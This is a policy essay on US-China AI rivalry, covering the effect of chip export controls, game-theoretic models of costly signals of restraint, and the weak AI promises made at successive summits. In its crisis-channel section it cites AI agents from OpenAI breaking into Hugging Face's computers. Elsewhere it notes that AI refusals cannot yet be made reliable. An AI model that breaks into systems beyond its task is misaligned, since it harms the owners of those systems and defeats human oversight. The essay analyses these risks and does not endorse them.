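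Critics of controls point to progress inside China. The controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that SMIC could process about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, 10% more than a year earlier.

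Most of that capacity is for older types of chip. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If those are the larger twelve-inch wafers, 60,000 is about an eighth of SMIC's total. Even so, SemiAnalysis expected 20,000 a month to be enough for millions of Ascend processor dies, and thought that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck. Other shortages, such as that of high-bandwidth memory, would remain.

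Both sides can be right, because a country can make far more chips than it used to and still fall behind a rival that is improving faster. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but that major bottlenecks remained.

China's lag in AI models is smaller than its lag in chips. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, a small lag for a country with a fraction of the compute. Better algorithms, distillation and rented chips have all helped. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that controls should be judged by the total compute gap, because they are half of a strategy that also expands American capacity. This makes sense if a large stock of chips becomes decisive later, for example when thousands of AIs do AI research. A large compute gap is less reassuring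 if what matters is how soon China can copy the best American model.

It is hard to know what China would have done without controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* listed the belief that controls would throttle Chinese chip production as an assumption of American policy in 2025. The opposite claim, that controls caused China's push for self-reliance, is also an assumption. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and it has built industries such as solar panels and electric cars without an American embargo. But Chinese AI companies preferred to buy from Nvidia before the controls, and Huawei has since gained customers it might not otherwise have won.

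The record can't show how much of SMIC's growth since 2022 the controls caused, or how much further ahead Chinese AI would be without them, because no similar country had the same industrial policy and unrestricted access to Nvidia chips. The effects of the moves in the table are also hard to isolate, because each American control coincided with something else, such as a tariff, an election or an allied measure, and six exchanges between the same two countries are too few to separate these influences. The timing of China's December 2024 ban makes retaliation very likely, but it doesn't show that a milder American control would have avoided a ban.

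The evidence is more useful for ruling out strong claims than for supporting them. Controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models, and after four years of pressure China has not produced a chip that matches Nvidia's best. The two governments have not escalated continuously either, since both stepped back in October 2025 and China held back again in November 2026.

### Two policies to 2030

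Analysts have no control case, but they can still compare scenarios. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times larger the stock of compute in the United States would be than the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the unregulated routes, so even the transactional one differs from the situation before November. The results for 2030 also depend on how fast China expands its own chip production.

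| | Transactional policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **2027** | 7 times (the peak) | 12 times |
| **2030, weak Chinese chip production** | 5 times | 17 times |
| **2030, strong Chinese chip production** | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement cuts China's compute in 2030 from 20% of the American total to about 6% if Chinese chip production is weak, and from 33% to 20% if it is strong. The proportional cut is still large when production is strong, but much smaller.

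On these figures, faster Chinese self-reliance can cancel the American gain from strict enforcement by 2030 but can't turn it into a loss. If controls backfire completely, so that strict enforcement guarantees strong Chinese production and a transactional policy guarantees weak production, the gap in 2030 is five times under either policy, but strict enforcement keeps it wider in 2027.

Three things could change that. China might expand production even faster than in Rhodium's strong case, and it would go on benefiting after 2030. It might also retaliate by restricting minerals. If the shortages reduced American compute by a fifth, the American lead under strict enforcement would fall from five times China's compute to four, and the two policies would no longer tie. Finally, China's compute would be less secure under a transactional policy, because much of it would belong to American cloud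 companies and Washington could cut it off in a crisis. Under strict enforcement with strong production, China would own far more of the compute it used, and the United States would lose that leverage.

The earlier years matter more if AI that builds its own successors gives the leader a decisive advantage within a few years, which Rhodium treats as the central disagreement in the debate. In that case, a 12-fold gap in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens in 2030. If such AI only speeds up ordinary progress, the United States would be gaining a temporary lead while losing sales and making its rival more independent.

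Rhodium thinks Washington will probably mix the two policies inconsistently, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because technology executives' influence in the White House keeps changing, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. That could leave the United States worse off than either policy would, because sporadically enforced controls still give China a reason to make its own chips while leaving it plenty of American ones to use in the meantime.

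## Can promises of restraint be believed?

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Washington restricted China's access to rented chips. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. A government could have made this promise whether or not it planned to keep it. The promise gives Beijing information about Washington only if a government with hostile plans would have had too much to lose by making it.

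The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, each state wants either security or advantage. A security seeker has the payoffs of a stag hunt, so it prefers to hold back if its rival will. An advantage seeker has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it would race even if its rival were certain to hold back. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. Before the main game, the states play a smaller one in which a state can make a concession. The concession is a costly signal if a security seeker would make it and an advantage seeker would not.

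Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The Soviet Union could defend itself without those units but would have needed them to invade West Germany. Sceptics in Washington suspected that Gorbachev was buying time to repair the Soviet economy before resuming the contest. If they were right, a Soviet Union that still sought advantage might have made the same cuts, which would make them weaker evidence of its aims.

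### What a concession has to cost

Suppose China considers giving up a weapon that is mainly useful for attack. Losing the weapon lowers China's payoff by k if it seeks security and by 3k if it seeks advantage. The other payoffs come from the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma matrices. If China keeps the weapon, Washington races, so both types of China race too and get 2.

If the concession persuades Washington to hold back, a security seeker gets 4 by also holding back, and an advantage seeker gets 4 by racing alone. Each gains 2. The security seeker loses k by making the concession, so it will make it if k is at most 2. The advantage seeker loses 3k, so it will refuse if 3k is at least 2. Washington can therefore use the concession to tell the two types apart when k is between about 0.67 and 2. Neither type makes the concession if k is higher. If k is lower, an advantage seeker has reason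 to bluff by making it, so Washington cannot safely treat the concession as evidence of restraint.

This assumes that China is sure Washington wants security. Suppose instead that China thinks this is true with probability u. A security seeker that concedes and then holds back gets 4 with probability u and 1 otherwise, minus k, which comes to at least 2 when k ≤ 3u − 1. An advantage seeker gets 4 with probability u and 2 otherwise, minus 3k, so it refuses when k ≥ 2u/3.

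| China's trust in Washington (u) | Costs that separate the two types |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 to 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.53 to 1.40 |
| 60% | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 40% | None |

A state must have some trust in its rival before it will risk showing restraint to earn the rival's trust. If China's trust in the United States is at 40%, it won't take that risk even if it only wants security, and Washington may read the lack of restraint as proof that China wants advantage.

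A large enough prize also leaves no workable value of k. If an advantage seeker valued racing alone at 10 instead of 4, it would gain 8 by fooling Washington and would refuse the concession only if k were at least 2.67. A security seeker would still give up no more than 2. For any concession to work, an advantage seeker would have to lose at least four times as much from it as a security seeker would.

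Game theorists call a message that costs nothing to send cheap talk. In the example, k is then zero, so both types send the message and Washington learns nothing. Cheap talk can still help when neither side gains by lying, as when two governments settle which office will answer the telephone. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that it may fail in a stag hunt, even though both hunters want the stag. In the stag hunt matrix, a state that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races, so it, like a state that plans to hold back, wants its rival to believe its promise of restraint.

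### A promise from a country about to win

A promise of restraint would be hardest to believe from a country with a decisive lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use such a lead to threaten their survival. The promise would limit how the United States uses powerful AI, but not how fast it builds it. They argue that giving this assurance is in the United States' own interest, because a rival that expects to be trampled may attack first. Such a promise is an attempt to solve the commitment problem that makes preventive war possible.

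Patell and Guest's model has three moves. The United States sends a signal, its rival attacks or waits, and if the rival waits, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 30 in a preventive war. An aggressive United States would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, and a restrained one would gain nothing. They compare four kinds of signal.

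| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise | The penalty may be far too small |
| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| **Instalment cost** | Later, whatever it does | Keeping up a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
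| **Reducible cost** | Now, with a refund for keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here. A restrained United States would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive type would also deter the restrained type. Kydd's concessions avoid this problem because the two types lose different amounts by making them.

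Tying hands can work in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. Both types then make and keep the promise, so the rival can trust it without knowing which type it faces. Ordinary penalties are far smaller. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them. Penalties that look heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

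Intentions can also change. Suppose the rival would lose 300 if it were trampled, ten times what it would lose in a preventive war. If the promise depends on leaders' good intentions, the rival waits only if it thinks the chance of their turning aggressive is at most 30/300, or 10%. The United States elects a president every four years, and the same president may want different things once domination is possible. A penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive president would still work after an election, which is a good reason to prefer penalties to assurances about character.

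### How sure is the rival?

Patell and Guest find that commitment is hard mainly when a rival is confident that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it for trampling. If the rival doubts all three, a modest signal may be enough. With the same costs, the rival attacks when it puts the combined chance above 10%. If it gives each of the three an independent chance of 50%, the combined chance is 12.5%, and it attacks. If a signal lowered the chance of trampling from 50% to 35%, the combined chance would fall to 8.75%, and the rival would wait.

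If the rival is sure of the first two, the signal has to bring the third below 10%. If it is also sure that the United States is hostile, it will read every promise as a trick to gain time, and only measures that remove the option of attack can help.

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest assess need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. It could also let more members of Congress see its most secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Such rules would need careful wording. One past bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, which might exclude an AI attack that lasted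 an hour and involved no soldiers. Announcing the rules might also alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were on the way.

Stronger measures would put more at risk:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But a country strong enough to trample its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back, or rich enough not to miss them.
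- **Active shields.** Some weapons could be built to fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about who had attacked first. A weapon that stops working outside a set area would be simpler, because it only needs to know where it is.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike could trigger the shutdown of the attacker's own data centres or weapons. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm could be disastrous.

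Developers could also try to build AI that cannot help with trampling, or that refuses to. But they do not know how to make a refusal completely reliable, and an inspector would have to confirm that no secret system existed without the restriction. An AI barred from designing weapons might also make a discovery in materials or biology that engineers could turn into a weapon. Barring it from all such dual-use research would remove much of the reason for building it. If each system helps to build the next, the restriction also has to carry over every time, and a mistake in it could become very hard to correct.

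Patell and Guest think Washington is far from accepting escrow and the other stronger measures today, and they do not claim that restraint is the best strategy available. They make a better case for the milder measures, which could help while rivals are still unsure. That is a reason to start early, before anyone has a decisive lead.

Company promises may matter too. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, so they may not distinguish much between a company and its government. Anthropic gives something up by admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. That decision shows how Anthropic behaves, but not what the Pentagon would do with the result.

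### What the two governments have promised

Since 2024 the two governments have made several promises about AI. None has cost either of them much.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Can the other side check? | Gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024:** talks on AI risk | Officials' time | Attendance, yes | Almost none |
| **Lima, November 2024:** human control over nuclear use | Close to nothing in peacetime | No | Speed, if a state fears a disarming strike |
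| **Washington, September 2026:** regular dialogue | Officials' time, perhaps some secrets | Attendance yes, candour no | Learning without sharing |
| **Washington, September 2026:** incident channel | Embarrassment | Sometimes, afterwards | Hiding a failure |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026:** humans in major military decisions | Slower decisions in battle | No | Speed |

The Geneva meeting, on 14 May 2024, was the first between the two governments devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The two sides issued separate accounts. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They held no second round before Biden left office.

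Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This time the two governments' accounts agreed. The United States conceded nothing by making the statement, because it had already adopted the policy and publicly urged China to do the same. China conceded slightly more, since it dislikes discussing its nuclear forces and had suspended arms control talks that July.

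No inspector could confirm that either country was keeping the Lima promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither would let an inspector study its nuclear command system. The promise also allows software to detect an attack, identify the attacker and recommend a response, as long as a president makes the decision, even with only five minutes to do so. But neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. That reason would weaken if AI made submarines easier to find, because a government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might want retaliation to be automatic.

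### One agreement, two names

At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI should stay "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi's remark is weak evidence about China's intentions, because a country that is behind in AI, whether it seeks security or advantage, would want the country ahead to slow down.

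The summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Such a difference could matter more in a treaty than it does in the dialogue's title.

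It is unclear whether the dialogue has taken place as planned. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed AI at trade consultations just before the summit, which may be why both texts refer to a "next" exchange. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides planned to share methods of testing advanced models. A week later the talks were still due. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but when Bessent described the next day what they had agreed, he did not mention a separate session of officials.

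Those remarks are also the main source for the Shenzhen understanding. Bessent gave two versions of it in one interview, which AsiaOne quotes. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, because a general could approve an operation and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. English-language reports rely on Bessent's wording, so it is unclear from them which version Beijing thinks it accepted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

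The broader version of the promise could become hard to keep. If AI can direct air defences or a swarm of drones faster than any officer, the side that waits for a human may lose the battle. Neither side could easily tell whether a human or an AI had made the other's decisions, so each would have to trust its enemy in the middle of a war. The narrower version is easier to keep, since leaders will usually want to decide for themselves whether to start a major operation.

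### Why the easy agreements come first

Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which probably explains why the two presidents could reach it. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. The two governments have agreed on things each would probably do anyway and left out the limits on chips, training and deployment that would require trust.

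George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most of their treaties because most treaties require little change in what they do. A good record of compliance may therefore be weak evidence of how the same states would behave if they could gain by cheating. Even if Washington and Beijing keep every AI promise they have made so far, each will have learned little about whether the other would keep a promise to slow down.

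The "peace declaration" that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen is an even weaker promise. The three leaders repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

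The two countries' economic concessions have not been good signals of restraint either. Washington allowed sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and a government that wanted only advantage might make the same deal for the money. China extended its pause on the mineral ban for only two months, so it gave up very little leverage. Gorbachev's disbanding of tank divisions was a better signal because the Soviet Union could not have rebuilt them in a few weeks.

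Easy agreements can still prepare the way for harder ones. Patell and Guest treat diplomacy as cheap talk that also gives governments the people and meetings they need to negotiate costlier commitments. Regular contact, unlike a single summit statement, gives each side a chance to notice when the other's aims change. It also lets a government find out whether its assurances are working before its rival decides to attack. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, made a similar point about the September summit in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), arguing that working-level contacts could make the calm less dependent on two leaders getting along.

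### What a crisis channel can do without trust

An incident channel can help governments even when they do not believe each other's promises. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet leaders could check his message against what the aircraft did, because their own ships were in the area and could watch.

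A warning can also be believable because of when it arrives. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing cannot tell whether the attack is an accident or a cover for a deliberate operation. Reporting the break-in raises Washington's payoff by 5 if it heads off Chinese retaliation, but the embarrassment lowers it by 1. If the attack was deliberate, an early warning also lets China stop it, which lowers Washington's payoff by a further 8, so Washington gains from warning early only if the break-in was an accident.

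| | Warning before the damage | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| **Deliberate attack** | 5 − 1 − 8 = −4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

China can believe an early warning because only a government that did not intend the attack gains by giving one. Once the attack has succeeded, a guilty government would offer the same explanation as an innocent one, so the explanation would not help China tell them apart. The warning also has to be detailed enough for China to block the agents, since an attacker could send a vague alert without weakening its own attack. Giving that detail might mean revealing how the agents work or which flaws they exploit.

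The channel therefore depends on arrangements that the two governments have not made public. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A company might also take days to tell its own government about an incident, too late for an early warning.

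China has sometimes refused to communicate during crises. It suspended several military contacts after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. At the September summit, the two governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Its most useful clause would be a duty to answer each other's calls. This would be easy to honour in calm times, but a crisis would test it within the first hour.
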